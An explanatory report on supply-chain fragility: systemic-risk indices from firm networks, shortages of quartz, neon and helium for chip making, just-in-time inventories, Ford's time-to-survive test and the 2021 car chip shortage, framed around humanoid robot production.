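Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, looked for critical firms in Hungarian tax records. Sellers there report value added tax on each sale to another firm, so the records show who bought from whom, and for how much. The researchers calculated an economic systemic risk index for each of 91,595 firms. They simulated removing the firm from the network, cut its customers' output according to the supplies they lost, cut its suppliers' orders, and passed the losses on to further customers and suppliers until they stopped spreading. The index is the share of the network's output lost by the end.

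The index was about 23% for 32 firms and below 1% for 99.8% of all firms. The 32 included both very large and very small companies. About a third were small firms that mattered only because they supplied one of the others, so revenue would have been a poor way to identify the 32.

The result depends heavily on how easily firms can do without an input. Diem and colleagues treated physical goods as essential to manufacturers and services as replaceable. When they made every input essential, 66 firms had an index of about 42%, and when they made none essential, no such group appeared. The list also changed quickly. Only 20 of the 32 firms on it in 2016 were still there in 2017, so a map of critical suppliers may be out of date within a year.

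Some dangers show up only when firms fail together. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) applied the same index to 86,385 firms in Ecuador. They left out the 95 firms whose failure alone would cut output by more than 10%, and searched the rest for dangerous combinations. They found 28 pairs, ten groups of three and one group of four whose joint failure would cut output by more than 90%. For the most extreme pair, the losses from separate failures add up to less than 0.4% of output, but the loss if both failed at once would be 94%.

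Two suppliers failing together can do far more damage than either failing alone, because each is at least part of the other's backup. In the network around Ecuador's seafood processors, the failure of one cargo handler with a third of the market cuts output by 6.5%. The failure of a much smaller handler, with 5% of the market, cuts it by only 0.2%, because its customers can turn to the others. If both stop, those customers have too few alternatives, and output falls by 35%. Such pairs are rare. None of two million pairs chosen at random caused a severe disruption, so an accident is unlikely to hit one. A war, an earthquake or an export ban is more dangerous, because it stops related firms at the same time.

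These percentages are almost certainly too high as forecasts. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the whole 2011 disaster reduced Japan's growth by less than half a percentage point. Fialkowski and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. Their calculation doesn't show whether a cascade takes days or months, and it leaves out inventories, prices and imports. In reality, an important factory that is short of an input can outbid others for it or buy it abroad.

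The calculation also assumes that all firms in an industry make the same thing, so it can understate or overstate the effect of a failure. It would count a maker of phone chips as a possible replacement for Naka, and it might show a factory stopping for lack of a part that the factory doesn't use. The index is more useful for deciding which firms to examine first than for predicting how much a failure would reduce output.

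### Methods of tracing and their errors

Diem and colleagues, citing a 2017 source, write that most companies do not know their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. Toyota's map shows that a company can learn them by asking, but this depends on suppliers at every tier knowing their own suppliers and being willing to name them. Suppliers may regard the names as trade secrets, and a new robot maker with small orders will have much less influence over its suppliers than Toyota had.

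Tax records don't depend on suppliers' willingness to share information, but they stop at the national border. They also record sales by company, without showing which factory made the goods. *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) lists nearly complete records for Belgium, Hungary, Ecuador, Chile, Japan and the Dominican Republic, none of them public. The list does not include the United States or China.

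Customs records, which Boehm and colleagues used in their study of the earthquake, show what crosses a border but leave out everything a supplier buys in its own country. When a trading company ships the goods, its name may appear instead of the manufacturer's.

Commercial databases often list only a firm's major suppliers, but Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that links worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending account for at least 88% of the connections to customers' customers. A database without them would omit the supplier of the four-cent gear. Their method needs no list of suppliers. It generates a network that fits both official statistics on what each industry buys and the distribution of firm sizes. Their American network has about 6.5 million firms and 340 million links. It can help an economist estimate how shocks spread, but the links are only statistically plausible, so a robot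 maker can't use it to find out where its bearings come from.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to reconstruct the supply networks of individual products. This could supply the detail that tax records lack. But a model that works from published documents will miss any supplier that nobody has written about, and it may list one that doesn't exist. Obscure makers of specialised materials are the most likely to be missing, and they are often the ones that matter. Each link needs to be checked against a contract, a shipment or the supplier itself.

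It makes sense to start with the humanoid parts that are hardest to replace. A robot maker with three reducer suppliers could ask each one which factories make its bearings, steel and grinding machines, and look for an address that appears more than once. It needs the addresses as well as the company names. Renesas made chips at ten sites in Japan, and a list of companies would not have shown that so many cars depended on one of those sites.

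## Checking the ultra-pure materials behind chips: quartz and neon

Making a robot's chips requires a few obscure materials that come largely from one town or a couple of companies. When one of these sources has trouble, people usually predict that chip plants will stop. They did so for neon in 2022, quartz in 2024 and helium in 2026, but no widespread stoppage followed. A forecaster needs to know whether the industry avoided one because it was safe or because it was lucky.

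### Growing silicon in a quartz bowl

A chip starts as a slice of a single silicon crystal. To grow the crystal, a manufacturer melts silicon at about 1,420°C in a large fused-quartz bowl called a crucible. A machine dips a small seed crystal into the molten silicon, then turns it and slowly pulls it upwards while silicon freezes onto it in the same crystal pattern. The manufacturer saws the resulting cylinder, which can weigh several hundred kilograms, into wafers.

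Molten silicon slowly dissolves the wall of the quartz crucible, so impurities in the quartz end up in the crystal, where even traces of some metals can ruin a chip. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Goodin, 2026), defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, has less than 10 parts per million.

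Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, produce high-purity quartz at Spruce Pine. Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* puts their joint share of the world's supply at over 80%. No official figure confirms this, since the Geological Survey has no total for world production. The category also includes quartz for lamp tubing, optical fibre and solar cells, and prices in 2024 ranged from $500 to $17,000 a ton, so chip makers' dependence on Spruce Pine could be higher or lower than 80%. It is probably higher for the purest grades, because deposits in Africa, Brazil and Russia match neither the purity nor the capacity of Spruce Pine, according to TechInsights.

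### Two weeks without Spruce Pine

Both companies stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm cut roads, power and water in the town, and five days later the Associated Press's *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products* (2024) reported that neither company had a reopening date.

The Quartz Corp (2024) told customers on 2 October that it expected no critical shortage in the short or medium term. It had raw quartz in Norway, where it purifies the material, and safety stocks of finished product, and its customers had their own stocks. The company had an incentive to reassure customers and did not publish the size of these stocks, but its forecast was correct. Sibelco announced on 10 October that it had restarted production and shipments. The Quartz Corp restarted gradually and expected to return to normal in "a matter of weeks". Goodin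 (2025), in the previous edition of the Geological Survey's summary, records minor damage at both companies and a return to full capacity in October.

No chip maker is known to have lost output. World chip sales kept rising that autumn, although the boom in AI chips could have hidden a small loss elsewhere.

The hurricane was a mild test because it did little harm to the mines and processing plants. The industry managed for a few weeks without new quartz from Spruce Pine. A flood that wrecked the purification equipment might have closed the plants for a year or more, and nobody outside the industry knows whether quartz stocks would have lasted that long.

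### Chinese and synthetic quartz

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Natural Resources announced reserves of more than 35 million tons of high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang. The quartz reached a purity of 99.995% to 99.998% in initial tests, according to Goodin. That is 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, at least two to five times as much as in Spruce Pine quartz. The Chinese quartz may still be pure enough for some solar crucibles, and every solar manufacturer that switched to it would leave more of the purest quartz for chips.

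Manufacturers can also grow quartz artificially. Goodin lists this cultured quartz as a usable substitute that is uncommon because of its price, about $200 a kilogram in 2025, compared with at most $12 for mined quartz. Chip makers could probably afford the difference. If a crucible takes 60 kilograms of quartz and yields enough silicon for 1,000 wafers, cultured quartz would add about $11 to the cost of a wafer, and a wafer of advanced chips costs many thousands of dollars to make. Getting enough cultured quartz would be harder. The United States imported only 70 tons of it in 2025, while US producers sold roughly 100,000 tons of mined quartz.

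A year after the hurricane, the quartz companies' problem was weak demand. Goodin's estimate of American sales fell from 200,000 tons in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, as solar manufacturers bought less. He rounds to the nearest 100,000 tons, so the true fall may have been much smaller. Both companies were still expanding, and Sibelco had planned to spend $200 million to double its capacity. Spruce Pine would therefore probably have some spare capacity if demand rose suddenly in 2026.

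### Neon from steelworks

Chip makers print patterns by shining ultraviolet light through a stencil onto a coated wafer. In most printing machines, the light comes from a gas-filled laser. An electric discharge makes argon and fluorine atoms pair up for an instant, and each pair gives off ultraviolet light as it breaks apart. More than 95% of the gas is neon, which helps carry energy to the other atoms without reacting itself. Impurities weaken the light, so the neon has to be about 99.999% pure, and operators replace the gas regularly as it becomes contaminated. The newest machines make light from droplets of tin instead, but many layers of even the most advanced chips still need the older lasers.

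Neon makes up only about 18 parts per million of air, so collecting it on its own would be very expensive. Steelworks already cool air until it turns liquid to extract oxygen, which leaves the neon behind as a gas. Many large Soviet-era steelworks had equipment to capture this crude neon, and companies in Ukraine purified the crude neon, some of which came from Russia.

Two of these companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped production when Russia invaded in February 2022. Estimates of how much neon supply the world had lost differed widely, partly because they measured different things. They came from Reuters, the market research firms TrendForce and Techcet, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the printing machines.

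| Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|
| About 70% | Ukraine's share of world neon capacity (TrendForce) |
| 45% to 54% | Share of the world's chip-grade neon from Ingas and Cryoin (Reuters) |
| Over 90% | Share of American chip-grade neon from Ukraine (Techcet) |
| Under 20% | Share of the neon in ASML's own factories from Ukraine and Russia (ASML) |

Neon prices had started to climb before the invasion. In China, a cubic metre cost about 400 yuan in October 2021 and more than 1,600 by late February 2022, and the price kept rising that spring.

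Neon stocks alone would not have been enough. Techcet's president, Lita Shon-Roy, thought the largest chip makers had at least two months' supply and many smaller plants had less. A two-month stock lasts four months if half of a plant's usual neon still arrives, but analysts expected new purification capacity to take between nine months and two years. On these figures, some plants should have run short by the summer of 2022, but none is known to have stopped production.

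An earlier scare explains much of this. Neon prices had risen by about 600% around the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Afterwards chip makers built up stocks, laser makers found ways to use less gas, and Chinese companies expanded purification. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO started work on its own neon plant in 2019 and finished it in January 2022, a month before the invasion. By that October the South Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix was buying 40% of its neon domestically. Recycling also helped, though some of the larger systems came later. It is unclear how much each of these measures contributed, but most took years, and companies might not have taken them for a material with no earlier scare.

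The amounts are also small. Techcet estimated that the chip industry used about 540 tons of neon in 2021. At the pressure of ordinary gas cylinders, that would fill little more than an Olympic swimming pool. A company worried about neon can store a year's supply, which it could hardly do with steel or natural gas.

### Helium in 2026

Helium has been a harder test because the interruption has lasted much longer. Chip makers use helium mainly to cool wafers, and most of it is a by-product of natural gas production. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz in early March 2026 and Iranian strikes damaged the gas plants at Ras Laffan.

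Spot prices doubled within weeks. But Fortune (2026) reported that spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market, which means few buyers paid the price that made headlines.

Estimates of Taiwan's exposure again conflicted. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, while Firstpost put Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at about 30%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in June that it expected no significant impact, though a forecaster who relied on the higher figure would have expected serious trouble there. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, so it has to buy only the remaining 10% to 20%.

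Chip makers could also outbid other users. According to Smith's *Helium Shortage Update* (2026), published by an electronics distributor, an advanced wafer costs about $18,000 and takes about $6 of helium to make. If helium became ten times as expensive, the wafer would cost 0.3% more. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, estimate that the chip industry uses about a quarter of the world's helium. If the world lost 30% of its supply and chip makers kept using as much as before, everyone else would have to use 40% less.

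Other users did run short of helium. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) reports that suppliers halved some laboratories' allotments and that Japanese facilities shut down instruments. The chip industry also had some difficulties. GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, expected the disruption to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter. Baptista's *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* reports that an executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of vacuum valves, said the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others.

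Reports gave South Korean chip makers four to six months of helium inventory. These figures probably include gas that suppliers had only promised, because liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its containers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*. The larger reserve is in underground salt caverns, and Petroni and Orru report that it exceeds the chip industry's annual use. This reserve equals at least a quarter of the world's annual use, enough to replace all of Qatar's helium for about ten months. But one of the three large caverns is in Russia, which restricted helium exports in April.

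Smith expected chip makers to feel constraints if the strait stayed closed for 60 to 90 days. Eight months after it closed, Qatari helium was still cut off, but a chemist who follows the market had heard of no chip plant shutting down, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Wang found from customs data that the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan by July (*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

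Helium supply is still at risk. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, Hsiao reported in *China's temporary helium export ban*, so three sources of supply had shrunk within five months. Qatar's energy minister said on 5 December that the damaged gas units would restart by mid-2029, according to Cabral (2026) in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*. The early estimate put the loss from this damage at 14% of Qatar's helium exports, or about 4% of world supply. Most of the missing helium therefore depends on shipping and the undamaged plants, and could return much sooner than mid-2029.

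### When a shortage would stop production

The same checks work for materials used more directly in robots. Suppose a plant that makes 60% of the world's supply of a special grease for reducers burns down. A forecaster can learn little from the 60% figure without knowing who uses the grease.

If reducer makers use only a tenth of the grease, the surviving plants still make four times what the reducer makers need. The grease costs very little per robot, so reducer makers can outbid the other buyers and keep producing.

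If reducers use nine tenths of the grease, the surviving plants can meet only 44% of that need, even if all other users give up their share. A six-month stock would then cover the shortfall for almost eleven months. That is long enough if the lost plant takes six months to rebuild, but if it takes eighteen, reducer output falls by more than half for about seven months, unless someone finds another grease.

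A permanent loss of supply is more serious than a temporary one because stocks eventually run out. If Spruce Pine closed for good, chip output would then depend on how fast producers could purify other quartz or grow it artificially. A doubling of demand would have a similar effect. The supply of by-products responds especially slowly to demand. A higher neon price won't lead steelworks to make more steel, though it may lead more of them to collect their neon. Gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, have the same problem because they come mostly from aluminium and zinc refining.

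Building ten million humanoids a year probably wouldn't double demand for any of these materials. The world builds about 90 million road vehicles a year, so if a humanoid needed as many chips as a car, the extra demand would be about a ninth of what vehicle makers already buy. Robot makers could outbid other buyers for those chips. Outbidding wouldn't get them enough of the scarcest reducers, because even the world's entire output would be far too small.

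## Working out how long stocks will last

Chip makers got through the shortages of neon and helium partly because they had weeks or months of gas in reserve. Car factories deliberately keep only a few days' supply of many parts, and sometimes only a few hours'.

### Just-in-time production

Kiichiro Toyoda, the founder of Toyota, had little money and few materials, so he wanted parts to arrive just in time for use. From the late 1940s, Taiichi Ono turned this idea into a working factory system. Toyota describes the aim as making "only what is needed, when it is needed, and in the amount needed". Each process takes parts from the one before it and sends back a card, called a *kanban*, to show what it has used. The earlier process makes only enough to replace those parts.

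A plant that holds one day of parts instead of thirty needs much less storage space and ties up far less money. It also finds mistakes sooner. Suppose a worn drill starts making the holes too wide in 1,000 valves a day. If ten days' stock of valves lies between the drill and the assembly line, the plant will have made 10,000 bad valves by the time an assembler notices. With half a day's stock it will have made 500, and the drill operator may still remember what changed.

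Small stocks are a disadvantage when a supplier stops delivering. The ten-day stock of valves delayed the discovery of the worn drill, but it would also have kept the line running for ten days after a fire at the supplier.

### The test developed at Ford

In 2011, floods in Thailand hit one of Ford's tier 2 suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. The company later spent three years working with David Simchi-Levi of MIT on a way to find such weak points in advance. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the method.

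Ford bought parts from about 4,400 tier 1 factories. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk review of all of them would take two or three years and would be out of date when it was finished. Such a review has to estimate how likely a fire, flood or strike is at each site. Before considering the causes of a disruption, Simchi-Levi and colleagues compared two lengths of time.

*Time to survive* is how long production can continue after a supplier stops. *Time to recover* is how long it takes until the supplier, or a replacement, delivers in full again. A supplier is dangerous if the time to recover is longer than the time to survive. For a single part on a single line,

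time to survive = stock ÷ (daily use − daily supply still arriving)

A line that uses 1,000 sensors a day and holds 10,000 in stock can keep running at full speed for 10 days after its only supplier stops delivering. If it has a second supplier that still sends 500 a day, the stock lasts 20 days. If the failed supplier needs 30 days to recover, the line stops for 20 days without the second supplier, or runs at half speed for 10 days with it.

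A whole company is more complicated, because its models share parts and some plants can take over work from others. Ford's software removes each site in turn for its full time to recover and searches for the response that loses the least profit. It minimises

f₁l₁ + f₂l₂ + … + fₙlₙ

where each l is the number of vehicles of one model that Ford fails to deliver, and each f is the profit on one of them. Suppose Ford has enough sensors for 12,000 vehicles during a stoppage, and customers want 10,000 pickups that earn $8,000 each and 10,000 small cars that earn $1,000 each. Sharing the sensors equally would lose 4,000 of each model and $36 million. Building all the pickups first would lose 8,000 small cars and only $8 million. The software assumes that Ford always finds the best response, so it probably underestimates the damage.

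In one run covering 4,534 sites, a stoppage at any one of 2,773 of them would have lost Ford no vehicles, while a stoppage at any one of 408 others would have caused a very large loss. (The researchers disguised some of Ford's data, so the true numbers may differ.) For many suppliers, the time to survive was less than a week. The damage was unrelated to how much Ford spent at a site, and some of the most dangerous sites made cheap, standard parts. One of these parts was a low-cost sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention because they spent so little on it. Ford was also monitoring more than 400 sites whose failure would have had little effect.

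The supply of cheap parts is also harder to protect. A seat supplier earns enough from Ford that it may agree to run a second factory in another region, but a sensor supplier earns too little to do the same. Low margins have also often left only a few sensor makers to choose from. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning vehicles to share standard parts, so that orders are large enough to give the buyer some influence.

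The time to recover is the least reliable number in the test. Simchi-Levi wrote in the Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* that suppliers tend to understate it because they know a manufacturer won't accept a long one. The time to survive shows where that error matters. A 30% error in a ten-week recovery estimate makes no difference if the line can survive for 50 weeks, but if it can survive for only three days, someone should visit the supplier and check the estimate.

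### The Aisin brake-valve fire

At 4:18 on the morning of Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at Aisin Seiki's main factory in Kariya, Japan. It destroyed the lines that made nearly all of Toyota's P-valves, which control the pressure on a car's rear brakes. Each valve was about the size of a packet of cigarettes and cost 770 to 1,400 yen (roughly $6 to $12). Aisin made 32,500 of them a day for Toyota and several other car makers.

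*Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant* (Reitman, 1997) reports that most Toyota plants had only four hours' supply of valves. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) puts the stock at about two days, perhaps because it also counts valves outside the plants. Toyota and its contract assemblers shut 20 of their 30 assembly lines on Monday, and practically all of them on Tuesday and Wednesday.

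Toyota estimated that it would take more than two weeks to get even a few of Aisin's machines working again, and six months to get new ones. Aisin instead sent its drawings to other companies, and 62 firms began preparing to make valves. They had to cover at least 100 types of valve, and most had never made one. They lacked Aisin's specialised machines, so they used general-purpose machine tools and whatever drills they could find.

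Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, finished the first prototype on Monday and began volume production on Tuesday. Denso freed about 40 machines by sending some of its other work to outside firms, and started at 1,600 valves a day. Brother, a sewing machine maker, spent about 500 hours of labour converting a milling machine that then produced 40 valves a day. One workshop with only six people made its own drills.

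The first 1,000 usable valves reached Toyota late on Wednesday. Another 3,000 came on Thursday, when the first plants reopened, and 5,000 on Friday. By Monday 10 February, nine days after the fire, the Toyota group was building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later it reached the planned 15,500. Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves and returned to nearly full output only at the end of March. A forecast based only on the roughly two months Aisin's factory took to recover would therefore have greatly overestimated the stoppage, because the supply of valves recovered in about nine days.

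After the fire, Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, or four and a half days of planned output, but later made up most of it with overtime. Nishiguchi and Beaudet still expected losses of 20 to 30 billion yen, partly because improvised production was expensive. Another week's stock of valves would have cost about 230 million yen, roughly a hundredth of that. The fire did not affect production at Isuzu, which had five days of valves and could switch to models that didn't use them.

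None of the companies that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed planned to give up just-in-time production. A car has more than 30,000 parts, and keeping a reserve of every one would cost too much. The researchers also argue that low stocks sped up the recovery, because workers who deal with small stoppages all the time become good at solving problems. That is plausible, but the suppliers were also losing millions of yen for every day that Toyota stayed closed, and they wanted its future orders. One fire isn't enough evidence to tell which of these mattered most.

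Simchi-Levi found that suppliers are too optimistic about recovery times, although Aisin and later the Naka chip plant recovered faster than first estimated. Toyota sent more than 400 engineers to Aisin, which few customers could do and a young robot company probably couldn't. Such a company might still get other workshops to machine an aluminium joint housing at short notice, but reducer gears would be much harder.

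### Ford's stoppage in September 2026

Ford, where Simchi-Levi developed his test, still runs out of parts. Reuters' *Ford F-150 truck production down for nearly a week in Michigan* (2026) reports that a supply problem halted production of Ford's best-selling vehicle, the F-150 pickup, at its Dearborn plant. Ford also cancelled some shifts in Kansas City, while its Kentucky truck plant increased production. On 30 September, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the factories were running again but the stoppage had reduced the quarter's wholesale deliveries, according to KSL's *Ford F-150 supplier disruption to impact third-quarter sales, CEO says*.

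Farley did not name the supplier, and Reuters could not find out what had gone wrong. The length of the stoppage shows the difference between the time to recover and the time to survive, but not how long either was. Ford may have had two days' stock of the part and a supplier that needed eight days to recover, or three weeks' stock and a supplier that needed four weeks. An outsider also cannot tell whether Ford had missed the risk or had known about it and accepted it.

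Ford faced a much longer supply gap after two fires at its aluminium supplier Novelis in late 2025. The fires reduced Ford's production by tens of thousands of vehicles and limited its truck output for much of 2026.

### Toyota's chip stocks

Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* reports that Toyota made an exception to just-in-time production after the 2011 earthquake and required its suppliers to hold two to six months of chips for it, depending on each chip's time from order to delivery. Toyota's own inventory almost doubled in the ten years after the earthquake, according to BloombergQuint's *How Toyota's Supply Chain Helped It Weather the Chip Shortage*. Toyota also uses *parallel sourcing*, which means it buys the same kind of part from different suppliers for different models and can shift orders if one supplier fails (Fortune, 2021).

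Matching the stock to the delivery time makes sense if another factory can take the order. If a chip takes four months to arrive and the company has four months' stock, it can order from the other factory on the day its usual one stops, and the new chips will arrive as the old ones run out. The rule doesn't work if every chip factory is already full, as was nearly the case in 2021.

Most car makers probably had very little stock when that shortage began, and McKinsey explains that an unexpected shortage causes immediate disruption when stocks are low. Toyota was still largely unaffected in March 2021. But in August it announced that it would build 40% fewer vehicles in September than planned. It blamed Covid outbreaks at parts factories in Southeast Asia as well as the lack of chips, so the cut doesn't prove that its chip stocks had run out. Those stocks seem to have protected Toyota for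 about half a year, but the shortage lasted much longer.

### The cost of fifty more days

Suppose a line makes 1,000 vehicles a day and holds a 10-day supply of a part, and the supplier would need 60 days to recover. To cover the other 50 days, the company must buy 50,000 more parts. That costs $100,000 for a $2 chip and $100 million for a $2,000 engine. If each vehicle earns $3,000, losing 50,000 vehicles costs $150 million.

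If nothing goes wrong, the company still owns the parts, so the real cost is holding them. Interest, storage and parts going out of date might add up to 20% of the stock's value each year.

| Part | Cost of 50 more days of stock | Yearly cost of holding it | The stock pays if such a stoppage happens more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 chip | $100,000 | $20,000 | Once in 7,500 years |
| $2,000 engine | $100 million | $20 million | Once in 7.5 years |

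If the company could make up half of the lost vehicles later, the stoppage would have to happen twice as often to justify the stock. Toyota made up more than half in 1997. Stocking the chips would still be an easy decision. Stocking the engines would be worthwhile only if the supplier failed about once every four years, and a company whose supplier failed that often should probably look for another one.

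Companies still run out of cheap parts because they use so many different ones. Suppose a vehicle has 10,000 parts, and the cheapest 9,000 together cost $2,000 per vehicle. Fifty more days of stock for all 9,000 would cost $100 million, as much as the engines. If the Ford test shows that only 400 of the 9,000 have a recovery time longer than their stock would last, and those 400 are average in price, fifty more days of stock for them would cost about $4.4 million.

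### Lean firms in good and bad years

Ortiz (2023), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, looked for the same trade-off across American industry in *Spread Too Thin*. He used company filings and news reports to identify about 185 listed manufacturers that had adopted just-in-time production, and compared them with other firms between 1971 and 2019. After adoption, stocks were about 13% lower relative to sales, and sales were 9% higher. Sales growth was also steadier than at other firms. Ortiz does not attribute these differences entirely to lower stocks, since better-run firms may be more likely to adopt just-in-time production.

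Sales fell 8.6% more at just-in-time firms than at other firms when severe weather struck a supplier's home area. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only 172 firms, and a less strict comparison found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The weather data also cover suppliers' headquarters, which may be far from their factories, though Ortiz thinks this error makes the estimated effect too small.

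He then built a model of the whole economy. Compared with an economy like that of the 1970s and 1980s, modern lean production raises profits by 8.8% in normal times but makes the fall in output more than twice as large when supplies fail. An earlier version, Ortiz (2022), compared the modern economy with one that had no just-in-time firms and found a fall only about 15% deeper. The finding that lean production deepens the fall therefore seems more reliable than either estimate of how much.

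American firms began holding more stock well before the chip shortage. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories, long live inventories* describes how inventories fell for several decades and then rose. In a model by the economist Carreras Valle, two opposing forces together account for about a third of the rise. Better technology lets firms hold less stock, while growing imports from China require them to hold more because the goods spend weeks at sea.

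It is less clear whether the 2021 shortage led to a lasting increase. Total inventories would be a poor way to find out because they include parts on ships, which give little protection. If a voyage takes 30 days, deliveries continue for 30 days after the foreign factory stops, but they also take 30 days to resume after it restarts. The voyage adds 30 days to both the time to survive and the time to recover, so the gap between them doesn't change.

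### Stocks during a fast ramp

When production grows quickly, a stock of parts covers fewer and fewer days. If a robot maker uses 1,000 of a part a day and holds 60,000, it has 60 days' supply. When its output doubles, the same 60,000 parts last 30 days. The forecast of ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 requires output to double about every six and a half months, so a stock that covered 60 days at the start would cover only 15 just over a year later.

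To keep 60 days of parts in reserve at that rate of growth, the company would have to buy about a fifth more parts than it used, or about a third more if output doubled every four months. This is a small expense for screws and cables. But if reducers are already the binding constraint, every reducer kept in reserve is one that can't go into a robot. A 60-day reserve would then cut robot output by about 17% in the slower case and 25% in the faster one. Robot makers would be tempted to keep almost no reducers in stock, and a short stoppage at a reducer factory could then halt assembly within days.

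## Estimating how long new capacity takes: the 2021 car chip shortage

Toyota's chip stocks protected it for about six months, but the shortage lasted about two and a half years. From the start of 2021 to mid-2023, carmakers were unable to build about 13 million vehicles because they lacked chips, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is - mostly - over for the auto industry* (2023). The average car contained only about $500 worth of chips in 2020, and many of the missing chips were simple controllers with old designs.

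### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

When the pandemic closed car showrooms in early 2020, carmakers and their suppliers expected a long slump and cut their chip orders. Chip makers then gave the freed capacity to manufacturers of computers and other equipment for working and studying at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021). Car sales recovered in the second half of 2020, but suppliers who ordered more chips had to wait behind the new customers.

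Other buyers were stocking up too. *Chipping Away at It* (2021), published by ECG, Europe's vehicle logistics association, describes how the Chinese company Huawei bought whatever chips it could before American sanctions took effect on 15 September 2020. That December, Volkswagen's joint ventures in China began having trouble getting chips. Bosch and Continental, two of the largest makers of car parts, warned that shortages would last six to nine months.

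BMW did not cut its chip orders in 2020, and in March 2021 it still reported no shortage. That supports the usual explanation that carmakers ran short because they had cut their orders, but those cuts can't account for the full two and a half years of the shortage. Motor Finance's *How the automotive industry has fared during the chip shortage* points out that chips took about six months to arrive and that car production was already picking up in mid-2020, so the industry should have caught up during 2021.

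Growing demand probably explains much of the rest. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, which summarises replies from more than 150 companies, median demand for the chips that buyers named was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. A new car also contained about 40% more chips than in 2019, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites, so the chips used in 100 cars in 2019 would be enough for only about 71.

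### The freeze, the fire and the lockdowns

Chip plants had been running at over 90% of capacity since the spring of 2020, which left little room to make up for lost output. A plant that normally runs at 90% and can temporarily reach 95% would need 18 months at the higher rate to make up for a one-month closure. Three interruptions hit the industry while it had this little spare capacity.

On 15 February 2021, a winter storm in Texas shut both of NXP's chip plants in Austin. NXP (2021) announced on 11 March that it had resumed initial operations and lost about a month of wafer production. Samsung's Austin plant also closed, but eeNews Europe reports an estimate that its lost week reduced the world supply of chips made on large wafers by only 1% to 2% for one month.

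On 19 March a fire broke out at Renesas's plant in Naka, which the 2011 earthquake had also closed. The damaged building resumed production on 17 April and returned to full output on 24 June. Renesas expected shipments to return to normal only around the third week of July, four months after the fire (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

Then Covid spread in Malaysia, where many companies test and package chips, the last steps of production. These steps need more workers than making wafers, which is largely automated. *This Southeast Asian country's COVID surge may worsen the car chip shortage* (Wu, Lee and Ngui, 2021) reports that companies could use only 60% of their workers during the June lockdown. Factories also had to close for up to two weeks if more than three workers caught the virus. STMicroelectronics lost 11 days at one plant, and Nissan closed its Tennessee factory for two weeks in August.

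An 11-day stoppage would have mattered much less in 2019. Buyers then had a median of 40 days' stock of the chips that later became hardest to get, but by 2021 they had less than five. Production losses peaked in the third quarter of 2021, at 3.5 million vehicles. Chips from Texas and Naka would have reached car plants months after the wafers were made, so the effects of all three interruptions probably overlapped. Some of those vehicles were also missing other parts. A shortage of wire harnesses from Vietnam contributed to Toyota's production cut that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a single COVID case rocked the world's biggest carmaker* (2021).

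### Why chip makers didn't build more plants

Most microcontrollers in cars use old chip designs, which are reliable and cheap but earn their makers little. TSMC made an estimated 70% of these chips, yet the car industry provided only about 3% of its revenue. A carmaker missing a chip worth a few dollars could lose the sale of a $30,000 car, while the chip maker lost only the price of the chip.

A chip plant typically takes two years or longer to build, so even an offer of several times the usual price would have been a weak reason to start one unless carmakers promised to keep paying. By late 2021 chip companies had committed $382 billion to new capacity. The research firm IHS Markit estimated that only 6% of it, or about $23 billion, would help supply the older chips that cars need.

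Expanding existing plants was difficult too. Many of them use 200 mm wafers, and equipment for that size was no longer readily available. In August 2021 IHS Markit reported that makers of chip-making machines were also short of chips. Early that year TSMC and other Taiwanese companies agreed to raise capacity by 2% or 3% in the near term, far less than the growth in demand.

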